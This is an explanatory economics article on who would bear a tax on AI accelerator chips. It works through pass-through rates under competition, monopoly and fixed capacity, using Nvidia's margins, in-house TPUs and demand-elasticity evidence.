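# Who Would Pay an Excise on AI Chips, and How Much Would It Raise Frontier Training Costs?

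## What is a chip excise, and who makes, sells and buys the chips?

A chip excise is a tax on the sale, manufacture or import of accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. An excise applies to a particular good, such as fuel or tobacco, whereas a general sales tax covers most goods. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known alternative.

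Nvidia, or whoever imports the chips, would pay the tax to the government, but other companies might bear some or all of the cost. If Nvidia raised its price by the full amount of the tax, and the cloud companies that buy the chips added the increase to their own charges, an AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI would bear the whole tax. If Nvidia instead kept its customers' bills the same and took the loss out of its profits, the developer would bear none of it. Almost any split between those two is possible, and under some conditions prices rise by more than the tax.

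Much of the debate over taxing AI gives little attention to who would end up paying the tax. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that a tax on graphics processors and data centers raises costs before any final product exists, and that these costs accumulate at each later stage of production. This objection is serious if buyers end up paying the tax, but much weaker if Nvidia does. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible tax instruments, that a careless design can put the burden on the wrong companies.

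A dedicated chip excise is so far only a proposal, and not a prominent one. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), an October list from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has just two entries under chips: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The US already has a mechanism for taking a 25% fee on some accelerator exports to China, as Tom's Hardware reported. The bills of 2026 would tax things other than chip sales. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy, August 2026) describes a House bill to tax tokens, the small units of data that models process, at a rate linked to unemployment. Another House bill would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and a Senate draft would tax data-center operators on their gross receipts. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate) would put an excise on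 "systemically important AI activity", which Faivre and Cen describe as a one-time tax, based on stock, on large AI companies. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Gordon and Patel), however, lists computing power among the things lawmakers have considered taxing.

### How a tax splits between buyer and seller

The incidence of a tax is who loses from it and by how much, regardless of who sends the payment to the government. Economists measure its effect on buyers with the pass-through rate, which is how much the price buyers pay, including tax, rises for each dollar of tax on a unit. The rate is 1 if buyers pay the whole tax and 0 if they pay none.

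In an ordinary hypothetical market, many small firms sell the same circuit board to many buyers. At $100 a board, buyers want 1,000 boards and sellers offer 1,000. Buyers want 10 fewer boards for each dollar the price rises, and sellers make 30 fewer for each dollar less they keep per board. The government then starts collecting a tax of $20 a board from the sellers.

A $20 tax raises the price of a board from $100 to $115. At that price, sellers keep $95 a board and make 850, which is as many as buyers want. If sellers charged $120 to pass on the whole tax, they would still keep $100 a board and make 1,000, but buyers would want only 800, so sellers would cut the price to sell the other 200. If sellers held the price at $100, they would keep $80 a board and make only 400, and buyers, who would want 1,000, would bid the price up. Because the price rises by $15 of the $20 tax, the pass-through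 rate is 0.75.

If the government instead collects the same $20 from the buyers, each buyer will offer the seller $20 less than before for any given board. The invoice price drops to $95, and the buyer still pays $115 in total.

| | No tax | Seller sends in the $20 | Buyer sends in the $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the invoice | $100 | $115 | $95 |
| Buyer's total cost per board | $100 | $115 | $115 |
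| Amount the seller keeps | $100 | $95 | $95 |
| Boards sold | 1,000 | 850 | 850 |

The split depends on how strongly each side reacts to price, and the side that can cut back more easily pays less. Elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%, and here it starts at 1. The matching figure for supply is 3. In a competitive market, the pass-through rate equals the supply elasticity divided by the sum of the two, or 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the two elasticities were swapped, buyers would pay only $5 of the $20. Buyers and sellers together lose a little more than the $17,000 the government collects, because 150 boards that were worth trading are no longer sold.

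A tax of a fixed amount per unit, like this one, is a specific tax. An ad valorem tax is a percentage of the price, such as $3,000 on a pre-tax price of $30,000 at a 10% rate. If circuit boards are identical, the two taxes have the same effect as long as both come to $20 a board. Accelerators, however, differ widely in price and computing power. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which draws on the research group's estimates of chip sales, includes prices of $25,000 for an H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2023 and 2024, and about $4,300 for Google's TPU v6e. The TPU has about 93% of the H100's rated computing power. A specific tax of $1,000 would therefore be 4% of the H100's price and 23% of the TPU's. A 10% ad valorem tax would be $2,500 on the H100 and $430 on the TPU, despite their similar computing power.

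The TPU looks so cheap partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values it at what Google pays its own supplier, but values Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay. A percentage tax would therefore apply to Nvidia's large markup, while the TPU's price includes no such markup.

### From the foundry to the AI developer

An accelerator changes hands several times before any model runs on it. Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, is typical. Nvidia designs the chip but doesn't manufacture it. It buys the two pieces of processed silicon that do the B200's calculations from TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips that others design). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. A packaging plant then mounts the silicon and memory together as one component. TSMC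 also does most of this packaging.

Epoch AI added up the costs of parts and manufacturing and estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, with a plausible range of $5,700 to $7,300. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia therefore keeps most of the sale price, and the foundry, the memory makers and the packaging plant share a much smaller sum.

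Very few customers use a chip on its own. Nvidia sells some chips to assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers. It also sells complete systems, along with the cables and switches that connect thousands of chips. Most B200s go into a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 of them and 36 ordinary processors. Epoch AI collected estimates for this rack ranging from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or about $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. A legislator would have to specify which of these products to tax. A 10% excise on a bare chip at $35,000 is $3,500. On a rack at the top of that range, it is about $4,900 per GPU, because the tax also covers networking and ordinary processors.

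The usual buyer is a very large cloud company, or hyperscaler, which installs the racks in a data center with power and cooling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of them use much of it themselves. They rent out the rest, so an AI developer buys computing time rather than chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave.

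OpenAI bears any of a tax that Nvidia remits only if the tax raises at least two prices, the one the cloud company pays for the hardware and the one OpenAI pays to use it. Either price might not rise, at least for a while. Google's position is different because it both rents computing power to other companies and runs its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

Google gets its own chips, called TPUs, through a shorter supply chain. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that into a physical design and places the order with TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom. Amazon has a similar arrangement with the chip designer Marvell for its Trainium accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) notes that TSMC makes the chips for all five hyperscalers and for Broadcom. An excise on manufacture could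 therefore be collected from TSMC for most of the world's accelerators, but TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan, so a government elsewhere would have to tax the sale or the import.

### Nvidia's margin and its share of the market

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier. Data-center products brought in $107.6 billion of it. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, was 74.8%, up from 73.4% in the same quarter of 2025. Direct costs were therefore about $29 billion. After another $9.2 billion of operating expenses, including research, Nvidia had an operating income of $77.5 billion.

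With profits on that scale, Nvidia could afford to absorb a sizeable tax. If a 10% excise had applied to all its data-center sales that quarter, and Nvidia had cut its prices just enough to leave its customers' bills unchanged, the tax would have come to about $9.8 billion, an eighth of its operating income. Nvidia's size alone does not show whether it would choose to absorb any of the tax.

Estimates of Nvidia's market share differ widely. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths, while the Chinese business site Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (August 2026) puts its share of the accelerator market at about 90%. Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. The lower one measures computing power and includes chips that Google and Amazon have made for their own use. The higher one looks like a share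 of spending, perhaps excluding in-house chips, though Huxiu does not explain it.

According to Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPUs added 22% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips in the third quarter of 2024, for only 9% as much money. An ad valorem tax is a percentage of the price, so Nvidia would make up more of the tax base than its share of computing power implies.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks down shipments for the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is the number of H100s that would match its theoretical peak speed.

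| Company | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

AMD is the next-largest company, after Nvidia, that sells GPUs to any buyer. Its data-center revenue, which includes ordinary server processors as well as accelerators, had more than doubled to $6.7 billion by the latest quarter Huxiu covers. That is still about a sixteenth of Nvidia's. Huxiu also puts Nvidia's profit margin roughly 20 percentage points above that of its closest competitor.

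In-house chips are the bigger challenge to Nvidia, and their shipments are growing fast. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026. Nvidia's largest customers therefore have a partial alternative to its chips. But according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and in a shortage a customer may want every TPU and every Nvidia chip it can get.

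Nvidia's pricing depends on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, because a seller deciding whether to pursue another sale weighs the extra revenue against that extra cost. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% is only a rough guide to marginal cost. It implies that a $35,000 accelerator costs Nvidia about $8,800, but it averages over everything the company sells, from gaming cards to networking switches to whole racks full of other companies' parts. Epoch AI's cost figure of $6,400 for a B200, combined with Huang's price range, implies a margin of 79% to 84% on that chip, though Epoch AI cautions that the actual margin is unknown. Cost of goods sold also includes expenses that one more chip would not change, such as write-downs of old stock. These points suggest that marginal cost is lower than the gross margin implies.

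Scarcity, by contrast, raises the marginal cost. When TSMC's production lines are full, Nvidia can get one more B200 only by giving up another chip that the same capacity would have produced. The lost profit on that other chip is part of what the extra B200 costs Nvidia, though it doesn't appear in the accounts. In a shortage, the true marginal cost of an accelerator could be several times $6,400.

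## How much of a tax does a seller with large margins pass on?

Nvidia could absorb a large tax out of its margins, but it wouldn't necessarily choose to. It charges whatever price brings in the most profit, and a tax changes which price that is. If buyers will accept a higher price, Nvidia has as much reason to charge it as a seller with small margins would.

How far the best price moves depends mainly on the shape of the demand curve, meaning how quickly buyers drop out as the price keeps rising. The size of the margin matters much less, and in some cases a larger margin leads to a larger price increase. All of this is easiest to see with a single seller that has spare capacity, so that every extra chip costs it the same amount to make. (When output cannot grow, the answer is quite different.)

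### The best price before and after a tax

Suppose a company sells 750 chips at $100 each, and its marginal cost is $25 per chip. If it raises the price by 1%, it earns another $1 on each chip it still sells but loses $75 of profit on each lost sale. If the increase drives away 1% of sales, the company loses about 75 cents for each chip it used to sell and gains $1, so it should raise the price. If the increase drives away 2%, the company loses $1.50 and should cut the price instead. The gain and the loss balance when the elasticity of demand, e, satisfies e × $75 = $100, so e = 4/3.

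A monopolist maximizes profit when its margin, as a share of the price, is 1/e, where e is the elasticity of demand. A 75% margin therefore implies an elasticity of 4/3, as long as the company has no rivals and already charges its profit-maximizing price. But this is only the elasticity at $100, and the effect of a tax depends on how buyers would react at higher prices, such as $120 or $180.

With linear demand, buyers want 10 fewer chips for each dollar the price rises, and at $175 they want none. The company makes no profit at $25, which is its cost per chip, or at $175, where nobody buys. Its profit is highest halfway between, at $100. A specific tax of $20 raises the cost of each chip to $45, which moves the halfway point to $110. Because the tax moves only one end of the range, the midpoint moves half as far, and the pass-through rate is 1/2. The company makes $42,250 at $110, compared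 with $41,250 if it either absorbed the whole tax or passed it all on.

If the elasticity is instead 4/3 at every price, the company earns the most by keeping its margin at three quarters of the price, which means charging four times its cost. A $20 tax that raises the cost from $25 to $45 therefore raises the price from $100 to $180, a pass-through rate of 4. For a constant elasticity e, the rate is e/(e − 1). Sales fall to 343 chips, but the company makes $135 on each one after tax. Its total profit is about $46,200, compared with $41,250 if it held the price at $100.

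If demand has constant elasticity, sellers with larger margins pass on more of the tax. A company with a 50% margin charges twice its cost and would pass on $2 for each dollar of tax. With linear demand, a seller with constant costs passes on 50 cents of each dollar, whatever its margin.

Exponential demand, where each extra dollar drives away the same percentage of the remaining buyers, falls between these cases. The company's best markup is then $75 whatever its costs are, so the $20 tax raises the price to $120. *A Note on the Effect of Cost Changes on Prices* (Bulow and Pfleiderer, 1983) proposed a family of demand curves, each with a pass-through rate that stays the same at every price, and all three curves belong to it.

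With linear demand, the remaining buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises. The elasticity goes from 1.33 at $100 to 1.69 at $110, so further increases soon lose the company too many sales. With constant elasticity, buyers are equally sensitive at every price.

Near the starting price, though, the three curves are almost identical. At $110, the company would sell 650 chips with linear demand, 656 with exponential demand and 660 with constant elasticity. An economist who observed a 10% price increase would have to tell these numbers apart to know whether the pass-through rate was 1/2, 1 or 4.

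Nvidia's actual figures would raise the top of that range. The price range Jensen Huang gave for the B200 is 4.7 to 6.3 times Epoch AI's estimate of its production cost. If demand had a constant elasticity and Nvidia were a monopolist with spare capacity, each dollar of a specific tax would raise the price by $4.70 to $6.30. This is better treated as an extreme case than a forecast, because buyers would have to stay equally sensitive to price however expensive the chips became.

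### Why a percentage tax raises the price less

A 25% ad valorem tax on the pre-tax price takes a fifth of what the buyer pays. If the buyer pays $100 including tax, the seller gets $80 and the government gets $20. The seller's profit on each chip is therefore 80% of the buyer's price, minus the $25 cost. This equals 80% of the difference between the buyer's price and $31.25.

So the seller behaves as if its cost had risen from $25 to $31.25 and it then had to hand over a fifth of its profit. Only the cost increase affects the price, because the price that maximizes profit also maximizes four fifths of it. With linear demand, the best price is halfway between $31.25 and $175, or about $103. With constant elasticity, it is four times $31.25, or $125.

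The government collects $20.63 per chip with linear demand and $25 with constant elasticity, compared with $20 under the specific tax. Yet the price rises by $3 instead of $10 with linear demand, and by $25 instead of $80 with constant elasticity.

The $6.25 is 25% of the marginal cost, so the tax raises the price less when the chip costs less to make. If a chip cost nothing to make, an ad valorem tax would be a pure tax on profits and the price wouldn't change. At a 10% rate, the tax adds $2.50 to the seller's effective cost and raises the $100 price by $1.25 to $10 on these two demand curves. A specific tax of $10 would raise it by $5 to $40.

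Hamilton's more general reason is that a tax is less likely to raise the price by more than its own amount if the tax on each unit depends on the industry's output. When a seller cuts output to raise the price, an ad valorem tax on each unit also rises, which makes cutting output less attractive, while a specific tax on each unit stays the same.

Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2010) note that for any specific tax there is an ad valorem tax that leads to the same output, but with more revenue for the government and less profit for the seller. In the example, an 80% ad valorem tax matches the $20 specific tax, because 80% of the $25 cost is $20. With linear demand, either tax raises the price to $110 and cuts sales to 650 chips, but the specific tax brings in $13,000 and the ad valorem tax about $31,800. But Kotsogiannis and Serfes also show that the usual argument for ad valorem taxes can fail when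 firms' costs are uncertain.

Evidence from real markets supports this. Delipalla studied cigarette taxes in a group of European countries with similar industries and found that specific taxes raised prices significantly more than ad valorem taxes did. Prices rose by less than the tax in both cases.

### A formula for everything between competition and monopoly

Circuit-board makers in a competitive market and a chip monopolist seem to follow different rules. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, derived one formula for a specific tax that covers both, along with the cases in between. In simpler letters than theirs, it is:

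ρ = 1 ÷ [1 + (e − θ)/s + θ/m + θ/k]

Here ρ is the pass-through rate, and the other symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the $100 example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Elasticity of demand for the whole market | 4/3 |
| θ | Market power: the margin as a share of the price, multiplied by e. It is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly | 1 |
| s | Elasticity of supply: the percentage rise in output that goes with a 1% rise in marginal cost | Infinite |
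| m | Curvature of demand | 1 if linear, −4/3 if elasticity is constant |
| k | The percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in θ | Infinite, because θ never changes |

The least familiar of these is m, the percentage change in quantity that goes with a 1% change in what Weyl and Fabinger call the marginal surplus. This is the amount that buyers who would have paid the old price save when the seller cuts its price to sell one more chip. In the example, the company has to cut its price by 10 cents, so the 750 buyers save $75 in total. With linear demand, the necessary price cut is always 10 cents, so the saving grows in proportion to the number of chips and m is 1. With exponential demand, the saving is always $75, so m is infinite and θ/m is zero. With constant elasticity, the saving shrinks as sales grow, so m is negative.

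Under perfect competition, θ is 0 and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + e/s), which gives 0.75 for the circuit boards, as before. Curvature has no effect because each seller is too small to consider how its own output affects the price.

Under monopoly, θ is 1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ [1 + (e − 1)/s + 1/m]. If the company has spare capacity and constant costs, s is infinite and pass-through depends only on the curvature of demand. It is 1/2 with linear demand and 4 with constant elasticity.

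Both pass-through rates are lower if the monopolist's marginal cost rises with output. If it rose by 1% for each 1% increase in output, the rate would be 0.43 with linear demand and 1.7 with constant-elasticity demand. If output could not grow at all, s and the pass-through rate would both be 0.

Weyl and Fabinger show that under monopoly, too, it makes no difference whether the seller or the buyers send a specific tax to the government. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, later corrected some formulas in that paper that deal with new supply entering a market, but did not correct this result.

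### How much buyers and sellers lose

In the competitive market for circuit boards, buyers and sellers divided the tax, and a higher pass-through rate meant that sellers lost less. Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist facing a very small specific tax loses an amount equal to all the revenue the government raises, regardless of the pass-through rate. Buyers lose an additional amount equal to that revenue multiplied by the pass-through rate.

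A tax of $1 on the hypothetical chip would raise about $750. The company would lose about $750, and buyers would lose about $375 with linear demand or $3,000 with constant elasticity. Together they would lose 1.5 times the tax revenue with linear demand and five times with constant elasticity.

The company can't recover its loss by raising the price because it was already charging the most profitable price. A slightly higher price brings in more on each chip, but the lost sales cancel almost all of the gain. Circuit-board makers, by contrast, can't raise the market price individually, but the tax raises it by making them all cut output at once.

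The losses exceed the revenue because the monopoly price was already keeping some buyers away, and the tax keeps away more. Each chip that goes unsold because of the tax would have cost $25 to make and was worth at least $100 to a buyer, so at least $75 of value is lost that neither the company nor the government collects.

With larger taxes, the monopolist loses somewhat more than the government collects. The buyers' loss in the table includes the extra they pay for the chips they still buy and the benefit they give up on the chips they no longer buy.

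| Tax and type of demand | Price to buyers | Chips sold | Tax raised | Seller's loss | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 specific, linear | $110 | 650 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $7,000 |
| $20 specific, constant elasticity | $180 | 343 | $6,900 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 25% ad valorem, linear | $103 | 719 | $14,800 | $14,900 | $2,300 |
| 25% ad valorem, constant elasticity | $125 | 557 | $13,900 | $14,500 | $16,100 |

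The seller loses between $10,000 and $15,000 in every row, while buyers lose between $2,300 and $40,000. The type of tax and the shape of demand therefore matter far more to AI developers than to Nvidia. If Nvidia were a monopolist with spare capacity, it would lose at least as much as the government collected, even if it passed the whole tax on to buyers. The Cato Institute could therefore be right to fear that buyers would pay, and those who hope Nvidia would pay could be right too.

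### Rivals and untaxed substitutes

Nvidia has rivals, so θ is between 0 and 1. In the standard Cournot model, a few identical companies each decide how many chips to make, and θ is 1 divided by the number of companies. With linear demand, the pass-through rate rises from 1/2 for one company to 2/3 for two and 4/5 for four. With a constant demand elasticity of 4/3, it falls from 4 to 1.6 and then to about 1.2. In both cases, the rate gets closer to 1 as the number of companies grows. At a rate of 1, the price buyers pay rises by exactly the amount of the tax.

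Ad valorem taxes are still better for buyers than specific taxes when an industry has only a few sellers. *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition* (Delipalla and Keen, 1992) models such an industry both with and without new companies entering. It finds that relying mainly on ad valorem taxes leads to relatively low prices and high revenue, and also to low profits if no new companies can enter.

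But accelerators are not identical, and their makers set prices as well as quantities. *Tax Incidence in Differentiated Product Oligopoly* (Anderson, de Palma and Kreider, 2001) found that when companies set prices for products that differ from each other, either type of tax can raise prices by more than the tax, depending on the curvature of demand. Either type can even raise the companies' profits in the short run.

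A tax can raise profits because it pushes all the companies to raise their prices together, which competition had kept them from doing. Suppose two identical companies in Cournot's model have a cost of $25 and a price of $100. With two sellers, a 75% margin implies a market elasticity of 2/3, half the figure for a monopolist. If that elasticity is constant, the pass-through rate is 4, and a small specific tax costs buyers four times the revenue it raises and increases the companies' combined profits by as much as that revenue.

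Rivalry can also weaken as prices rise, which the k term in the formula measures. When every accelerator is expensive, many customers who turn down one maker's chip would buy none rather than a rival's, so each maker faces less competition from the others. Weyl and Fabinger find that this raises the pass-through rate. Their formula assumes that all the companies are alike, but Nvidia is much larger than AMD. They extend the analysis to unequal companies and find that sellers bear more of a tax if it falls mainly on those with the most market power.

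All these models assume the tax applies to every seller. If the law covers only some accelerators, customers can avoid the tax by switching to the others. Suppose two companies each sell 750 chips at $100, again with a cost of $25 per chip and linear demand. When either one raises its price by $1, it loses 10 sales, five of them to the other company. Here is what a $20 specific tax would do.

| | Tax on both companies | Tax on the first company only |
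|---|---|---|
| First company's price | $113.33 | $110.67 |
| Second company's price | $113.33 | $102.67 |
| Change in first company's profit | −$9,600 | −$13,100 |
| Change in second company's profit | −$9,600 | +$4,100 |

When only the first company pays the tax, it raises its price by less and loses more profit. Its rival wins customers and raises its own price a little, though it owes no tax. The closer the substitute, the stronger these effects are. If the rival could supply unlimited chips of equal quality at a fixed price of $100, the first company couldn't raise its price at all.

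The most important substitutes are the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. A law that taxed only merchant chips, which anyone can buy, would leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia would then have to absorb more of the tax to keep Google and Amazon as customers, although it could avoid doing so as long as both companies wanted more chips than all their sources combined could supply.

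Even an ad valorem tax that covers all chips favors in-house ones, because it applies to a much lower price for similar computing power. Nvidia is therefore likely to pass on less of an ad valorem tax than the single-seller example suggests, at least to customers with chips of their own. A specific tax per unit of computing power would remove this tax advantage, but it would not resemble a tax on profits the way an ad valorem tax does.

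Accelerators already in data centers would also escape a tax on new sales, and they remain useful for years. PC Gamer reported in May 2026 that, according to Nvidia, rental prices had risen since January by 20% for the H100 and nearly 15% for the older A100. If an excise raised the price of new chips, owners of old ones could probably charge more for them. But those owners can't make more H100s, so this substitute limits Nvidia's price much less than a rival factory would.

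### How buyers of accelerators respond to price

There seems to be no published estimate of how accelerator sales respond to price. The nearest evidence comes from the market for the tokens that AI companies sell. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so prices can be compared while the model stays the same.

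Across about 32,500 daily observations, a 1% higher price was associated with 1.11% fewer tokens sold (standard error 0.22). Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. More importantly, customers who leave one host usually go to another, and a tax on all accelerators would raise every host's costs. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller, at least in the short run.

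The demand for chips is probably even less elastic. Chips are only part of the cost of a token, so a 10% rise in their price raises the cost of tokens by less than 10%. Data-center owners could offset some of the increase by using chips more efficiently, but they can't replace chips with electricity or buildings.

An elasticity below 1 would not fit the simple monopoly model. If a 10% price rise reduced a monopolist's sales by less than 10%, it would earn more revenue from fewer chips, so it should keep raising the price until buyers became more sensitive. With an elasticity that low, either competition is holding Nvidia's price down, or Nvidia is setting its price with later years in mind, when customers will have had time to adjust. If competition is the reason, a tax on every accelerator could raise prices by more than the tax, as in the example with two companies.

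Other evidence suggests that demand is more elastic. Flight (2026), in *Elastic Expectations*, a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports that token prices fell by 40% between the end of June and mid-August. In July, spending on AI per employee rose by 49% among the top 1% of firms and by 9% at the median firm. An elasticity above 1 would make spending rise as prices fall. But firms were already adopting AI quickly and better models kept coming out, so spending might have risen without any price cut. Flight calls the evidence tentative and says that good data on prices and quantities are scarce. Some theoretical work, such as *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), simply predicts that demand for running AI models will be elastic.

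AI developers might also respond to expensive chips by hiring more researchers and running fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can make this trade in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When they measured computing power directly, a 1% change in its price relative to wages shifted the mix of computing and labor by about 2.6%, which suggests that one can easily replace the other. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was about zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes these findings as inconclusive and suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

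Even a good estimate of the elasticity would leave the curvature unknown. Measuring curvature requires sales data at several widely different prices, with everything else unchanged. Economists can't get this from Nvidia's sales figures, because demand has grown so fast and shortages have often limited how many chips customers could buy. Assuming a convenient curve doesn't help either. In a 2009 version of their paper, Weyl and Fabinger warn that most of the demand curves economists commonly use restrict the pass-through rate in advance without good reason. For example, an analyst who fits a straight line to a monopolist's sales is assuming a rate of 1/2 or less.

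Weyl and Fabinger offer some indirect clues. They suggest that pass-through is high for products that a few buyers value far more than others do, and low for products that save everyone about the same amount of money. If people's willingness to pay for a product were proportional to their income, the spread of top incomes in most countries would imply that a monopolist with constant costs raises its price by $1.50 to $3 for each dollar of tax.

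Accelerators partly fit both descriptions. The value of AI seems to vary enormously between users. In Flight's data, firms at the 90th percentile spend 54 times as much per employee as the median firm. This suggests high pass-through, though heavy spending isn't the same as willingness to pay more for each chip. But many buyers are cloud companies that rent out their chips at similar market rates. They may all find new chips unprofitable at about the same price. If so, sales would drop sharply above that price, and Nvidia would have to absorb much of the tax.

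## Who pays when chip output cannot grow?

In the earlier examples, a chip company with spare capacity responded to a tax by making fewer chips and charging more for each one. But if a company already sells every chip it can make and would profit from selling more, it earns the most by keeping its output and the total price customers pay the same, and paying the tax out of its profits, unless the tax is very large.

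This result assumes that the company charges as much as it can without losing sales. Nvidia probably charges less than that. If so, buyers could pay the whole tax even though output can't grow.

### A fixed number of chips

Suppose a small chip company faces the demand curve P = 175 − Q, where P is the price buyers pay and Q is the number of chips they want. Each chip costs $25 to make. With spare capacity, the company would charge $100 and sell 75 chips, but its suppliers can provide parts for only 50. It can therefore raise the price to $125, the market-clearing price, at which buyers want exactly 50 chips. The company makes $100 on each chip, or $5,000 in total.

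The government then introduces a specific tax of $20 a chip. If the company adds the tax to its price, buyers pay $145 and want only 30 chips, so it earns a profit of $3,000 and leaves two fifths of its capacity idle. It earns more by keeping the buyers' price at $125, because it still sells 50 chips and makes $80 on each, or $4,000 in total. The whole $1,000 of tax comes out of its profit, and the pass-through rate is 0.

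When chip output cannot grow, the tax changes neither the number of chips nor how much buyers want them, so the price buyers pay stays the same. The chip seller pays the tax out of its scarcity rent, which is the income above what it needs to keep producing that it earns because supply can't expand. Fuel taxes can work the same way when refineries are already running at full capacity.

A large enough tax reduces output. If the company makes 49 chips instead of 50, it can charge $126 each instead of $125. It loses the $125 from the chip it no longer sells and gains $1 on each of the other 49, so its revenue falls by $76. It also saves the $25 production cost and the tax on that chip. Cutting output therefore raises profit only if the tax is more than about $50 per chip.

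| Specific tax | Chips sold | Price to buyers | Seller keeps after tax | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | $125 | $125 | $5,000 |
| $20 | 50 | $125 | $105 | $4,000 |
| $50 | 50 | $125 | $75 | $2,500 |
| $60 | 45 | $130 | $70 | $2,025 |
| $80 | 35 | $140 | $60 | $1,225 |

The curvature of demand, which mattered earlier, has no effect when the tax is below $50. Above $50, each extra dollar of tax raises the price by 50 cents, as it would if the company had spare capacity.

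The threshold would be higher if 50 small companies made one chip each. None of them could raise the market price much by holding back its only chip, so they would all keep producing until the tax reached $100, the full difference between the price and the cost. The threshold is also higher for an ad valorem tax. The company in the example would keep making 50 chips at any rate up to 200% of the pre-tax price. At 200%, the government would collect about $83 of the $125 that buyers pay.

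For a single seller, the threshold for a specific tax is P × (1 − 1/e) − c, where P is the market-clearing price, e is the elasticity of demand at that price and c is the marginal cost. In the example, the elasticity at $125 is 2.5, so the threshold is $75 − $25 = $50. Here is the same calculation for an accelerator that sells for $35,000 and costs $6,400 to make, Epoch AI's estimate for the B200.

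| Elasticity of demand for the seller's chips | Largest tax that leaves the price unchanged | As a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $600 | 2% |
| 1.5 | $5,300 | 15% |
| 2 | $11,100 | 32% |
| 3 | $16,900 | 48% |

If the elasticity of demand is 2, even a 30% tax would leave the price unchanged. At 1.25, almost any specific tax would raise it. Below about 1.2, the seller would earn more profit by making fewer chips even without a tax, so capacity would not limit its output.

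The elasticity in this table is for Nvidia's chips alone, and it is higher than the elasticity for all accelerators. If Nvidia's rivals are also at full capacity and keep selling everything they make, any chips that buyers give up are Nvidia's. Nvidia has three fifths of the market, so it would lose about 1.7% of its sales for each 1% fall in total sales. A market-wide elasticity of 1 would then give a threshold of about $7,600, or 22% of the price.

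### How tight is supply?

In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August 2026, finance chief Colette Kress said she expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double that fiscal year, but the company expected enough supply for growth of only about 70%.

An analyst asked which limits were the most severe, suggesting memory, foundry capacity and data center power. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, didn't rank them, but said the entire supply chain was under strain and "running flat out". By November the outlook had improved slightly. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned that month, raised the growth forecast to 75%.

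For tax incidence, output is fixed if a change in price would not change it, even if it grows by 75% in a year. If the suppliers' factories are full and new ones take years to build, decisions that companies have already made largely determine how many accelerators Nvidia can sell in 2027, whatever it charges for them.

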